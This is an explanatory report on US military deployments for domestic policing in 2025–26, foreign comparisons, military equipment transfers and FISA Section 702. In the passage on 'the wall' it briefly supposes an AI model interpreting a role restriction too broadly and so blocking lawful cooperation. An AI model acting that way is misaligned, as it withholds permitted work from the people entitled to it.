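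On December 23, the Supreme Court refused in *Trump v. Illinois* to lift a lower court's block on the president's use of Guard troops around Chicago. He had taken command of the troops, also to protect immigration officers. The justices refused because they read "regular forces" as the regular military. The Justice Department pointed out in its *Defendants-Appellants' Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in a related appeal, that the parties there had never litigated this point. The ruling nevertheless removed the legal basis for the deployments in Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

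A week later the government stopped fighting for control of the California Guard, without conceding that California was right (*Trump Administration Retreats in Newsom Lawsuit Over National Guard Deployment*, 2025). On December 31 the Ninth Circuit ordered the government to return the troops to the governor, and Trump posted the same day that he was withdrawing the Guard from all three cities. He credited the soldiers with greatly reducing crime (quoted in Davis Vanguard, *Trump Administration Concedes Court Battle over California National Guard*, 2026), although his lawyers had argued for six months that the troops in Los Angeles were not there to enforce the law.

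The government then tried to end the litigation. Oregon was willing to let the government drop its appeal if the trial judge kept enforcing her permanent injunction, because Trump was still threatening to send troops back to Portland, according to OPB's *Trump administration asks court to drop its appeal* (2026). Moore (2026) reports in *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* that California opposed dismissal and the Ninth Circuit refused to let the government drop the case.

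The court ruled 2–1 on October 23, 2026. A Trump appointee cast the deciding vote, according to the San Francisco Chronicle. The majority held that the president had probably acted illegally when he took command of the Guard in June 2025. It also rejected his claim of a rebellion as outside a "range of honest judgment," in a passage quoted in the governor's press release, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026).

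The October decision concerned who could command the Guard. It did not settle what the troops could do once they were under federal command, so it was not a ruling against military policing. It also came some ten months after the troops had gone home. Somin, a law professor who welcomed the ruling, acknowledges that it has little immediate effect. It matters more for future cases, because judges in the western states now have a precedent for examining a president's claims of an emergency.

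### Washington and the border

The limits that ended the Los Angeles deployment have less force in the capital. The District of Columbia has no governor, and its National Guard always answers to the president, so he does not need to take command of it first. The Justice Department has long held that the D.C. Guard can help the police without breaking the Posse Comitatus Act, because it is not in federal service in the ordinary sense. Hegseth announced in August 2025 that troops in Washington would "stand with their law enforcement partners," and said the Guard had done the same in Los Angeles.

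A federal judge ruled against the Washington deployment in November 2025, but an appeals court let it continue during the appeal. The appeals court was still hearing arguments in October 2026, more than a year after the patrols began, according to Scripps News' *Appeals court presses Trump administration on legality of DC National Guard deployment* (2026).

In April 2025 Trump told civilian agencies to let the military take over federal land on the Mexican border, including a 60-foot-wide strip that runs along much of the border in California, Arizona and New Mexico. The Pentagon turned stretches of the border into "national defense areas," which legally belong to military bases that may be far away. The one in New Mexico became part of Fort Huachuca, in Arizona.

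Somebody who crosses the border there is also trespassing on a military base, so soldiers may stop and search them and hold them until civilian officers arrive. The government argues that commanders have always been allowed to protect their bases, and courts do accept that as a military purpose outside the Act. But a base normally exists for some other reason and needs guarding as a result, whereas this land became a base so that soldiers could guard it against migrants. If courts accept the government's argument here, the president can widen the military's police powers by turning more land into bases.

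The trespass charges have had mixed success. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New Mexico dismissed about a hundred of them because prosecutors had not shown that the migrants knew they were on military land. The migrants still faced charges of illegal entry. The dismissals made the new military areas less useful to prosecutors but did not stop soldiers from detaining people.

A Justice Department memo reported in September 2026 also addresses military arrests of migrants. Soldiers outside the defense areas could not justify such arrests as protecting a base. They would need the Insurrection Act, another statute, or a court that accepts that stopping migrants is a military task in itself.

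### Did the rule restrain anyone?

The Posse Comitatus Act influenced behavior in Los Angeles. Soldiers left arrests and home searches to civilian officers, and the Marine who detained the veteran did not question him. Military officers who had studied the Act for years applied it before any judge told them to. Such compliance never produces a court case, so a record built from lawsuits probably understates it.

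The Act did much less to stop soldiers from making police operations larger, faster and more intimidating. An immigration official testified that the troops' presence deterred people who might have tried to hinder or protest an arrest. The chain of command was the weak point. Soldiers were trained to report violations of their rules, but nobody is known to have reported one, as one would expect when the department has told them that the activities in question are legal.

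The litigation also forced officials to explain their decisions under oath and made their emails public. It is less clear whether the litigation shortened the operation. Troop numbers were falling as the protests faded, but Hegseth was still extending the deployment for those who remained. Breyer's ruling on police work came almost three months after the first soldiers arrived, and it was not in force when they left.

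So the rule against soldiers doing police work held in the central cases, arrests and investigations, but gave way in less central ones. A separate rule about who commands the Guard ended the deployment. When the president broke that rule, a governor lost control of troops, and a judge could fix the problem by ordering them back. If an Army analyst used an AI model to search civilians' records, no governor would lose troops, a judge would have none to order back, and the people in the records would be in much the same position as the plaintiffs in *Laird*.

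### McCord's proposal

McCord, who once led the Justice Department's national security division, published the proposal for a single, enforceable statute in September 2026. The events of 2025 support the idea. The administration could choose among section 12406, a claimed inherent power and the status of a strip of land, and each raised a different legal question. California won at trial on the police work issue but did not get an order that took effect.

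The executive branch would probably object, judging by the government's appeal brief. In it, the government complained that Breyer tried to "superintend" the president's control of the Guard, and that his order would prevent almost any protection of federal officers at work. A president facing real violence may have only hours to decide, and a court that gets the facts wrong could leave people in danger. Judicial review after the troops arrive would reduce that risk, but it would repeat the delays in the Los Angeles case unless the statute set short deadlines.

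A new statute could also backfire, because Congress would have to list the cases in which soldiers may act as police, and a list written after a frightening event might be longer than the current one. Presidents who claim an inherent power to protect federal property would probably keep claiming it whatever the statute said. Any bill would also need the signature of a president whose powers it reduced, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

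## How do other states divide soldiers from police, and what happens when they stop?

The single statute McCord proposes would make US law more like that of Germany, whose constitution lists the cases in which soldiers may act at home. Britain mostly lets ministers decide when soldiers may do so. France and Italy give much of their ordinary policing to forces with military status, and Mexico has put its main federal police force under the defense ministry.

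### Germany's list of exceptions

Article 87a of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, lets the government use the armed forces for defense. Any other deployment needs express permission in the constitution itself. Most of the permissions date from 1968:

- Under Article 35(1), all public authorities help one another, so the military can lend the police equipment and technical support.
- Under Article 35(2) and (3), troops may help the police after a natural disaster or a "particularly grave accident." One affected state can ask for them, and the federal government can send them if the danger crosses state borders.
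- Under Article 87a(3), soldiers may guard civilian property and direct traffic once parliament has declared a state of defense or tension.
- Under Article 87a(4), soldiers may help the police fight organized insurgents with military weapons, but only if the insurgents threaten the state's existence or its democratic order. Either house of parliament can end the deployment.

Like German law, the Posse Comitatus Act requires express authorization, but Congress can add an exception with an ordinary statute, while adding one in Germany takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament.

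Germany's 2005 Aviation Security Act allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. Six people challenged this power before anyone had used it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006) gives two main reasons for striking it down. The constitution's disaster clauses did not allow military weapons, because troops who help the police may use only the kinds of equipment that police have. Killing innocent passengers to save other people would also treat them as objects and violate their dignity, even if they were about to die anyway. The judges found no dignity violation in shooting down a pilotless aircraft, but they struck down that part of the law too because it relied on military weapons.

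The court's two senates later disagreed about the weapons ban, so all the judges decided it together. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) replaced the absolute ban with narrow conditions. The event must be catastrophic in scale and already under way, and military force must be the last resort. A threat does not qualify merely because it is too much for the local police. Dangers from a demonstrating crowd do not qualify either, so a German government could not have used the disaster clauses to send troops to protests like those in Los Angeles. Justice Reinhard Gaier dissented because he thought the majority had in effect amended the constitution.

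The ruling also requires the whole cabinet to approve any deployment across state borders, even in an emergency. In 2013 the court therefore struck down a clause that let the defense minister approve a deployment, in agreement with the interior minister, if the cabinet could not act in time. The governments of Bavaria and Hesse brought that case and, unlike California, did not have to show any injury.

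### A jet over a protest camp

German courts have been more permissive when the military only gathers information. Before the 2007 G8 summit at Heiligendamm, the state of Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania asked the armed forces to look for buried tools and sabotaged roads. Tornado jets flew seven missions, and one jet passed about 114 meters above a protesters' camp. The military gave the police 19 photographs, some showing groups of people at the camp.

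The Green parliamentary group argued that the government should have asked parliament first. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Application in Organstreit proceedings relating to Bundeswehr deployment in Heiligendamm rejected* (2010) explains that the group lost because the limit in Article 87a protects people's freedom and gives parliament no right of its own. This meant that only the people affected could complain.

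A woman who had stayed in the camp did complain, and lost twice before her case reached Germany's highest administrative court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht. In *Faktischer Eingriff in die Versammlungsfreiheit durch Tiefflug eines Tornado-Kampfflugzeugs über Demonstranten-Camp* (2017), the court held that the flight was intimidating enough to interfere with freedom of assembly, and sent the case back to the lower court more than ten years after the flight. But it did not consider the flight a forbidden deployment, because the jet was helping the police find out whether a danger existed.

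That is hard to reconcile with the Constitutional Court's 2012 ruling, which counted using soldiers or their equipment "to threaten or intimidate" as a deployment. The two are consistent only if the purpose of the flight matters more than its effect on the people below. If it does, an army analyst who searches records for the police would probably be giving technical help, at least under Article 87a.

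### Drones and the meaning of defense

A drone over an airport may belong to a hobbyist, a criminal or a foreign army, and the authorities may have only minutes to tell which. On February 26, 2026, Germany's lower house, the Bundestag, passed a law that lets soldiers use force against drones. Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) reports that the governing conservatives and Social Democrats voted for it together with the far-right AfD. The upper house let it through on March 6.

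The law allows weapons and other means, such as jammers, to prevent a particularly grave accident. The federal government (Bundesregierung) explained its reasoning in *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025). Soldiers may use force only if the drone appears to be meant for an attack on people or critical infrastructure and nothing else would stop it. When a state requested this help, the defense minister used to decide in consultation with the interior minister. Now the defense ministry decides alone and can delegate the decision down the chain of command.

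The law builds on the earlier rulings, but it leaves two gaps. The disaster clauses don't allow soldiers to shoot down a drone that only films a power plant, because it threatens no catastrophe, though soldiers may help the police find it. And if an attack crosses state borders, the whole cabinet has to approve the deployment, and the attack may be over before it does.

Neither gap matters if the drone counts as a matter of defense. The government considers an incursion by a foreign state's military drones to be one, and soldiers could already stop such an incursion by force before the new law. The law requires the federal police to tell the armed forces about any signs of such a case. The armed forces then decide whether they may act, which means they judge for themselves whether a case gives them these additional powers.

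A failed drone attack at Leipzig airport reopened the debate in August. An expert quoted in Volmer's *Muss die Bundeswehr die Drohnenabwehr übernehmen?* (2026) thought the police would be unable to cope by the time attackers used drones guided by fiber-optic cable. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Günther* (2026), Daniel Günther, the conservative premier of Schleswig-Holstein, considered amending the constitution, arguing that drones make it hard to tell a foreign threat from a domestic one.

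Groh (2026), in *Im Zweifel ist alles Verteidigung* ("When in doubt, everything is defense"), rejects both an amendment and a broader reading of "defense." She thinks the present rules are adequate as long as the police and the military practice for such crises together. Her position keeps military and police roles separate, but it depends on the police getting equipment and training faster than attackers improve their drones.

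### Britain and Northern Ireland

Britain has no codified constitution and no equivalent of the Posse Comitatus Act. When a police force or other civil authority asks for military help, defense ministers decide whether to provide it. Soldiers sent to help normally have the same powers as any other citizen. They may use reasonable force to prevent a crime, and prosecutors can charge them if they use more. After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, ministers sent nearly 1,000 soldiers to guard important sites under police command. The soldiers went back to barracks within about a week.

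The outcome was very different in Northern Ireland, where troops arrived in August 1969 after the police lost control of rioting in Londonderry and Belfast. Many Catholics welcomed them at first as protection from Protestant crowds and a mostly Protestant police force. The army lost that goodwill as it imposed a curfew, searched homes and, from August 1971, arrested suspects for detention without trial.

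On January 30, 1972, paratroopers who had orders to arrest rioters opened fire in Londonderry after a civil rights march. They killed 13 people, and a fourteenth died later. An early inquiry largely cleared the soldiers. A second, led by Lord Saville, concluded in 2010 that none of the victims had posed a threat that justified shooting them. Only one soldier has stood trial for murder over the killings, and a judge acquitted him in October 2025.

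In February 1972, judges in Belfast held that Northern Ireland's parliament had no power to authorize soldiers to disperse crowds. The British Parliament passed a retroactive law within about a day, so soldiers kept the power to disperse crowds.

From the mid-1970s the government put the police back in charge in Northern Ireland, with soldiers in support, but the military operation did not end until 2007. By then the army had killed about 300 people. Paramilitary groups killed far more, and the police had already failed before the troops came, so the army's killings do not prove that Northern Ireland would have been safer without troops. Ministerial approval allowed a quick response but set no condition for ending the deployment.

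### Soldiers who are police

France and Italy both use military forces to police civilians, which is a problem for the view that protecting people's rights depends on keeping the military out of policing. France's National Gendarmerie has about 100,000 members and polices the countryside and small towns, where around half the population lives. Gendarmes are legally soldiers, so they may not strike and can serve in military operations abroad. Italy's Carabinieri have been a separate armed force since 2000 and belong to the defense ministry.

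The French Gendarmerie and the Italian Carabinieri follow civilian direction when they do police work. The French interior minister has been in charge of the Gendarmerie since 2009, and the Italian interior ministry directs the Carabinieri on public order. Prosecutors or judges direct both forces' criminal investigations, as they do for civilian police. Since 2017, French gendarmes and police officers have followed the same rules on firing their weapons.

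France's gendarmes and Italy's Carabinieri have serious failures on their record. In 2014 a gendarme's grenade killed Rémi Fraisse, a young man protesting against a dam in southern France, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2025 that France had violated his right to life. Italian courts convicted two Carabinieri over the fatal beating of Stefano Cucchi, who died in custody in 2009. But civilian police have done similar things. At the 2001 G8 summit in Genoa, a Carabiniere shot a protester dead, and the civilian state police raided the Diaz school while activists were sleeping there. The European Court of Human Rights later found that a man the police beat in the raid had suffered torture.

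Military status therefore doesn't seem to decide how a force treats people. Supporters of separation can fairly reply that gendarmes and Carabinieri train as police from the start, so they are not the combat troops that worry the Inter-American Court. France and Italy also send ordinary soldiers onto the streets. French soldiers have patrolled stations and other public places since the 1990s, and in much larger numbers since the terrorist attacks of January 2015. Italy has run a similar standing operation since 2008. These soldiers mainly patrol and stand guard, while the police and gendarmes investigate.

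The political danger is harder to dismiss. In 1964 General Giovanni de Lorenzo, who commanded the Carabinieri, drew up a plan to occupy key sites and detain people on a prepared list. He had previously run military intelligence, which kept files on more than 150,000 Italians. Nobody carried out the plan, and historians disagree about how serious it was. But he could draft it because he led a force that had both military discipline and police stations across the country.

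These forces would also complicate a restriction on AI. If a company licensed a model to Italy's defense ministry for "defense," a Carabiniere investigating a burglary would be a defense employee. To keep the model out of police work, the license would have to exclude criminal investigations, not just the civilian police.

### Mexico removes the line

Mexico's constitution used to be about as strict as Germany's. Article 129 limited the military in peacetime to functions with an exact connection to military discipline. But in 1996 the Supreme Court allowed soldiers to help civilian authorities who asked for them. President Felipe Calderón sent troops against the drug cartels in December 2006. More than 67,000 soldiers took part in policing after that, according to Flores-Macías and Zarkin's *The Militarization of Law Enforcement*.

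Mexico recorded fewer than 9,000 homicides in 2007 and about 27,000 in 2011. The deployment may have contributed to the increase by splitting cartels into rival factions, but the cartels were already fighting one another, which was one reason Calderón ordered it. In 2018 the Inter-American Court held Mexico responsible for the disappearance of three people whom soldiers took away in the state of Chihuahua in 2009.

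In 2019 Mexico's government created a National Guard to take over policing from the troops. The constitution described it as civilian, though most of its members came from the army and navy. A 2022 law gave the defense ministry control of the Guard, but the Supreme Court struck down the transfer in April 2023 because it contradicted the constitution. So the governing coalition amended the constitution in September 2024 to make the Guard part of the defense ministry. Article 129 now also lets the military perform whatever functions the constitution and ordinary laws assign to it.

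The government has since reported a steep fall in killings, which supporters of the new arrangement can cite. It is hard to know what the Guard contributed, because President Claudia Sheinbaum also expanded civilian intelligence and investigation at about the same time.

### The experiment in Cali

Governments tend to send soldiers where crime is already bad or getting worse, which makes the soldiers' effect on crime hard to measure. Blair and Weintraub (2023), in *Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security*, avoided this problem by randomizing military patrols in Cali, Colombia's third-largest city. Cali had 46.7 homicides per 100,000 residents in 2018, more than three times Bogotá's rate. The city had approached Weintraub about an evaluation, and Blair told Brown University (2023) that officials "were convinced that we would find this approach effective."

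In two of the most violent districts, the researchers randomly assigned 214 city blocks to repeated army patrols on weekday nights. Another 275 blocks, the control group, received no patrols. The researchers analyzed 765 blocks next to the patrolled ones separately, in case crime moved there. They used official crime records, surveys of more than 10,000 people and reports from civilian monitors who walked with the soldiers.

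| Outcome on patrolled blocks | Result compared with control blocks |
|---|---|
| Recorded crime during the patrols | No clear change |
| Recorded crime in the weeks afterward | 0.11 more crimes per block, an increase of 69% |
| Residents or their households as victims of crime | No clear change |
| Residents witnessing crime afterward | Higher |
| Residents' sense of safety | No clear change |
| Business owners' sense of safety | Probably higher |

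The more reliable finding is that crime did not clearly fall during the patrols, even at night, when soldiers were on the street. The estimated effect is close to zero, although the margin of error allows for a moderate rise or fall in crime.

The later rise in crime, about 24 extra crimes across all the patrolled blocks, is less certain. If the patrols had no effect, a different random choice of blocks would still produce a gap that large about 14 percent of the time. People may also have become more alert and reported more crimes. Blair and Weintraub doubt this, because the crimes residents said they had witnessed were mostly not the kinds that increased in official records.

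The results on abuse also don't fit the usual argument against military policing. Only 10 of 2,085 people in one survey reported abuse by soldiers, while 72 reported abuse by police officers. Reports of police abuse were more common on patrolled blocks, though that difference is also uncertain. Colombian soldiers can detain suspects but not arrest them, so the patrols may have led police officers to make more arrests and mistreat more people in the process. The official complaints and the monitors' reports showed no increase in abuse.

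The soldiers may have behaved better because monitors were watching. The program was short and limited to one city, and nationwide protests broke out just as it ended. Cali's gangs control small areas, so the results may not apply where a cartel runs a whole region. The trial added soldiers to existing policing and had no comparison group that received extra police instead, so it doesn't show whether spending the same money on police would have done more good.

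The patrols had a clearer effect on people's political views than on crime. *Mano dura* (Blair 2025), a follow-up study, analyzed the same randomized patrols using opinion surveys, interviews and a test of whether people would give something up to act on their views. According to FIU's summary of the study, the patrols improved attitudes to the military and increased support for using soldiers in policing, punishing suspects without trial, and a military coup in response to rising crime. If the same thing happens elsewhere, deployments could become harder to end even when they don't reduce crime.

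### Latin America more broadly

Flores-Macías and Zarkin distinguish police who adopt soldiers' weapons and methods from soldiers who take over police work, which they call constabularization. Their main evidence is a comparison of Latin American countries. In Brazil, soldiers patrolled city streets on nearly 100 days in 2016. Honduras created a military police force in 2013 to fight drug trafficking. Flores-Macías and Zarkin argue that such policies have blurred the line between soldiers and police across the region and damaged public safety, human rights, police reform and the legal order.

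The pattern is worrying, but this kind of comparison cannot show how much of the damage the soldiers caused. In a presentation that shares the article's title, *The Militarization of Law Enforcement*, Flores-Macías lists weak states, electoral incentives and US foreign policy as reasons governments militarize. A weak state may have more violence and abuse regardless of who does the policing.

Politicians have an electoral incentive to militarize policing. In *Militarization and Perceptions of Law Enforcement in the Developing World* (Flores-Macías and Zarkin 2021), people across Mexico compared pictures of officers whose uniforms, weapons and other features varied at random. Military uniforms and weapons made officers look more effective and, more surprisingly, more respectful of civil liberties. The experiment measured only first impressions, but politicians also respond to those.

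Studies of US police with military equipment are less consistent. *The Consequences of Militarized Policing for Human Rights*, an article on Mexico, notes that several of them found no reduction in crime and no improvement in officers' safety, while others found benefits. Because these studies examine police departments, they provide little evidence about soldiers doing police work.

### When the police are the problem

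Governments that use soldiers for policing often have good reason to be dissatisfied with their police. Blair and Weintraub describe many Latin American police forces as poorly trained, poorly equipped and reputed to work with organized crime. Police who take bribes from criminals do little to deter them. Soldiers tend to be better trained and more disciplined, and the public often trusts them more.

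Mexico provided an extreme example. Genaro García Luna took bribes from the Sinaloa cartel while he ran the federal police as security secretary from 2006 to 2012, and a New York jury convicted him in 2023. A president who suspects that the head of the police works for a cartel can hardly wait years for a new police academy to produce results.

However, soldiers who do police work are offered the same bribes as police. The Zetas, one of Mexico's most violent cartels, began with deserters from the army's special forces. Soldiers also usually lack training in investigation, which is needed to punish most crimes. The longer soldiers fill the gap, the less pressure a government feels to repair its police. The argument for using soldiers is strongest for a short deployment with a plan and a budget for replacing them. The first version of Mexico's National Guard was supposed to be that plan.

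### Why some lines lasted

| State | Who can change the main limit | Who has enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Two thirds of both houses of parliament | The Constitutional Court, in cases from individuals and state governments |
| Britain | Ministers, or Parliament by ordinary law | Courts and public inquiries, usually long afterward |
| France and Italy | Parliament, by ordinary law | Prosecutors and judges, case by case |
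| Mexico | Two thirds of Congress and most state legislatures | The Supreme Court, until the amendment of 2024 |

Mexico's experience is evidence against relying on constitutional text alone. Its constitution was nearly as hard to amend as Germany's, but one coalition had the votes to amend it, and the policy was popular.

Germany's limit differs from Mexico's old one in two ways that may have helped it last. It lists the specific events that justify a deployment, so a court can check whether one has happened. Individuals and state governments can also challenge a law before it harms anyone, whereas the American plaintiffs in *Laird* could not challenge Army surveillance that early. In France and Italy, the most useful feature is probably that a civilian prosecutor or judge directs each investigation, whether the investigator belongs to a civilian or a military force.

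These cases don't prove that the legal rules made the difference. Germany wrote its limits after a dictatorship, and its police have never faced anything like Mexico's cartels. A country with competent police can keep a strict rule because it seldom needs soldiers, so good policing may be more a cause of the rule's survival than an effect of the rule. Britain's experience also suggests this. It kept soldiers out of routine policing on the mainland with some of the weakest legal limits of the five countries, but the same limits did little in Northern Ireland once the police had lost control. The five countries differ too much in wealth, history and levels of violence for a comparison to separate these explanations, and the Cali trial doesn't help because it tested the effect of patrols, which were randomized, rather than the effect of laws.

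## Do these separations cover equipment and data?

The jet over the Heiligendamm protest camp did not count as a military deployment because it was only helping the police find out about a danger. American law also lets much of the military's equipment and information go to the police, though it keeps soldiers away from arrests and searches. An AI model is equipment that mainly produces information, so the looser rules on sharing may matter more for AI than the ban on soldiers doing police work.

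### What the military may hand over

The U.S. Code chapter *Military Support for Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* allows the military to share information, equipment and training with police, though section 275 of the same chapter keeps soldiers from taking a direct part in searches and arrests.

Under section 272, the secretary of defense may make military equipment available to federal, state or local police. No court appears to have decided whether "equipment" includes software. If it does, the statute would allow the secretary to let a sheriff's office use an AI model on the Army's servers, though the vendor's contract might forbid it.

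Section 271 lets the military give the police any information relevant to a crime that it collected "during the normal course of military training or operations" (U.S. Code, *Use of information collected during military operations*, 2011). It also requires the secretary to make sure the police promptly receive intelligence on drug trafficking and other police matters, as far as national security allows (FindLaw, *Use of information collected during military operations*).

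Congress probably had chance discoveries in mind, such as a Navy patrol spotting a smuggler's boat. A 1981 House bill covered only information from military operations. The present law also covers information from training, and it requires planners to consider, as far as practicable, what the police need to know. A training flight can therefore follow a route useful to the police.

AI could make chance discoveries far more common. A pilot notices only what is below the aircraft, while a model that searches a whole database for a military purpose could find evidence of thousands of minor crimes. The Defense Department's ban on surveillance for the police would probably stop an analyst from searching the database at a detective's request, but it would not stop the analyst from passing on what a lawful military search had found.

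### Surplus equipment

The 1033 program, named after a section of the defense authorization act for 1997, transfers surplus military equipment to police departments, which pay for shipping and upkeep. Much of it is ordinary equipment such as office furniture, but it also includes rifles, night-vision goggles and mine-resistant vehicles. The Defense Department keeps ownership of the weapons and armored vehicles and can demand them back.

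In 2014 police in Ferguson, Missouri, confronted protesters with armored vehicles and rifles. The next year President Obama banned transfers of grenade launchers, bayonets, tracked armored vehicles and a few other items, and police had to return the ones they held. President Trump lifted the ban in 2017, President Biden imposed new limits in 2022, and Trump revoked those in 2025. None of these changes needed a vote in Congress.

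The program's rules allow only law enforcement agencies to receive equipment. In 2017 investigators at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, tested this by inventing a federal agency and applying for equipment. The program's staff did not check that the agency existed and gave the investigators more than 100 items originally worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles and simulated rifles.

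### Did the equipment reduce crime?

When the Trump administration lifted the ban in 2017, the Justice Department cited two new economics papers that credited the equipment with reducing crime.

Simply comparing counties would not have shown this, because a county with rising crime may ask for more equipment. Vincenzo Bove and Evelina Gavrilova therefore used national military spending. When the military buys more, it later discards more, and counties that regularly take surplus get a larger share of it for reasons unrelated to local crime. They estimated that 10 percent more equipment prevented about six crimes per 100,000 residents. Matthew Harris and his co-authors used a related method and also found less crime, along with fewer assaults on officers and fewer complaints from citizens.

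The method was reasonable, but the data were not good enough for it. Both papers relied on records the Defense Department released in 2014 under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment*, Gunderson, Cohen and colleagues checked those records against more detailed audit data and concluded that the earlier findings were not credible. According to Criminal Legal News' *Study*, they compared the 2014 and 2018 records and noticed that equipment had vanished from some departments' inventories and had appeared in others' when those departments were not allowed to acquire it. With the better data, the team found no evidence that the equipment reduced crime.

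Part of the trouble is that an inventory lists only what a department has on one date. If a department received an armored vehicle in 2008 and returned it in 2012, a list from 2014 won't show that it ever had one. Lowande's *Police demilitarization and violent crime* (2021) used 3.8 million archived inventory records to measure such errors and found that earlier researchers had missed most of the variation in how much equipment departments held.

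Lowande then compared departments that had to give up equipment under Obama's recall with departments that did not, and found about the same violent crime and officer safety afterward in both groups. This is more convincing than comparing departments that chose to get equipment, because the federal government decided what had to go back. But the recall covered only a few kinds of items, so the result is weak evidence about the rifles and wheeled armored vehicles that the police kept.

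Bad records also undermine studies that blame military equipment for making police more violent, as the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* points out. The benefits of 1033 are unproven, but that doesn't show that the equipment has no effect.

The Defense Department had trouble tracking equipment that it still owned, even though rifles have serial numbers and armored vehicles are easy to spot. An AI model that runs on one central server might be easier to track, because the server can log each use. An open-weight model would be harder to track, because users can download it and run it without its developer. In LSU's *New Study Findings* (2020), Tom Clark, one of Gunderson's co-authors, recommends that programs like the Defense Department's fund and require reporting from the start.

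### The Army's files on civilians

Collecting information can cause problems even when no equipment changes hands. During the riots of the 1960s, Army commanders had a legitimate need to know what their troops might face if a governor asked for help, but the Army ended up watching people who had nothing to do with riots. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), the Army's domestic intelligence program had about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. The agents monitored and infiltrated civil rights, antiwar and women's groups.

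Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, exposed the program in a magazine article in January 1970. Senator Sam Ervin held hearings, and in March 1971 the Defense Department issued a directive that barred most collection of information on people with no connection to the military. The Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs who challenged the program in *Laird v. Tatum*. Ervin's bill against military surveillance of civilians did not pass, so the main restriction was the department's own directive.

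After further inquiries into the FBI, the CIA and the NSA, Congress did legislate on wiretapping, passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, to listen in on someone, the government generally has to show a special court probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent.

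Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, covers much of what FISA leaves out. It limits what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans, but if they come across signs of a crime while doing something else, they may keep the information and pass it on. They may also lend specialized equipment and experts to other federal agencies, and to local police when lives are in danger. The reforms therefore restricted the collection of information more than its later use.

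### The wall

FISA created a new risk that prosecutors would use its orders to gather evidence they could not have obtained with an ordinary warrant. A FISA order requires probable cause to believe that someone works for a foreign power, which is different from probable cause to believe that the person has committed a crime.

To prevent this, courts asked whether foreign intelligence was the "primary purpose" of the surveillance. The Justice Department restricted contact between intelligence investigators and prosecutors, and in 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno formalized these restrictions, which became known as "the wall."

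In August 2001 the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the September 11 hijackers, was in the United States. He was a suspected member of al-Qaeda, and an agent investigating the group's bombing of the warship USS Cole wanted to join the search for him. Headquarters refused because the agent worked on criminal cases. The agent wrote back that "someday someone will die" and that the public would not understand the reason.

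The official commission on the attacks later concluded that everyone involved had been confused about the rules, and that the agent could legally have joined the search. The National Guard apparently made a similar mistake during the 1992 Los Angeles riots. A complicated restriction can prevent lawful cooperation because people who are afraid of breaking it also avoid actions it allows. The same could happen with an AI model if its users, or the model itself, interpreted a role restriction too broadly.

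Congress removed most of the wall in October 2001. Under the Patriot Act, foreign intelligence only has to be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, and intelligence officers may consult prosecutors. The FISA court tried to keep part of the separation, but a special appeals court overruled it in 2002. The judges thought FISA had never required a wall, but they still did not allow the government to use FISA to investigate ordinary crimes unrelated to foreign intelligence.

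### Searching for Americans

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, makes the separation harder to maintain because it does not require a court order for each target. *Reforming Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the section to a gap between foreign and domestic intelligence that inquiries found after September 11. Intelligence agencies had about 350,000 foreign targets under Section 702 in 2025. If an American emails one of those targets, the agencies get the email.

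The FBI is both a police force and an intelligence agency, and it may search its share of this material for an American's communications without a warrant. In 2024 Congress in effect created a role restriction inside the FBI by barring agents from running a search solely to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions such as a threat to someone's life. A supervisor or lawyer must approve each search for an American in advance. Section 702 has lapsed, but its rules still apply to surveillance that the FISA court approved before the lapse.

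The word "solely" makes this restriction fairly weak. An agent who can name a plausible intelligence purpose may also look for evidence of a crime, and an outsider has little chance of proving what the agent was thinking.

Searches have nevertheless become much rarer. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the FBI counted 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, although the 2025 figure was higher than in 2024. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, told Congress that the true number may be much higher because the FBI failed to track all of its searches.

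Critics want a court involved because of the FBI's record. The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, including searches for Black Lives Matter protesters, people involved in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and donors to a congressional campaign. House Intelligence Committee Democrats reply that the 2024 law made more than 50 reforms and improved the FBI's compliance.

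The legal argument against requiring a warrant is that the government already obtained the messages lawfully. CSIS's *Section 702* compares searching them to a tax fraud investigation, in which investigators do not need a warrant to read returns the suspect has already filed. It adds that the FISA court has held four times that searching messages already collected is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment.

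The comparison is flawed because the tax authority meant to get the return from the taxpayer, while the government collects the American's messages through surveillance aimed at someone else. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal appeals court in New York also disagreed with the FISA court, holding in 2019 that searching the stored messages needs its own constitutional justification. The trial judge later ruled that the FBI should have had a warrant, but admitted the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

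The government wants Section 702 restored without a warrant requirement and says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Supporters of Section 702 hope to attach an extension to the annual defense bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms.

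Existing court orders let the collection continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target. In June, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would replace a program that a court reviews every year with one the president could authorize alone.

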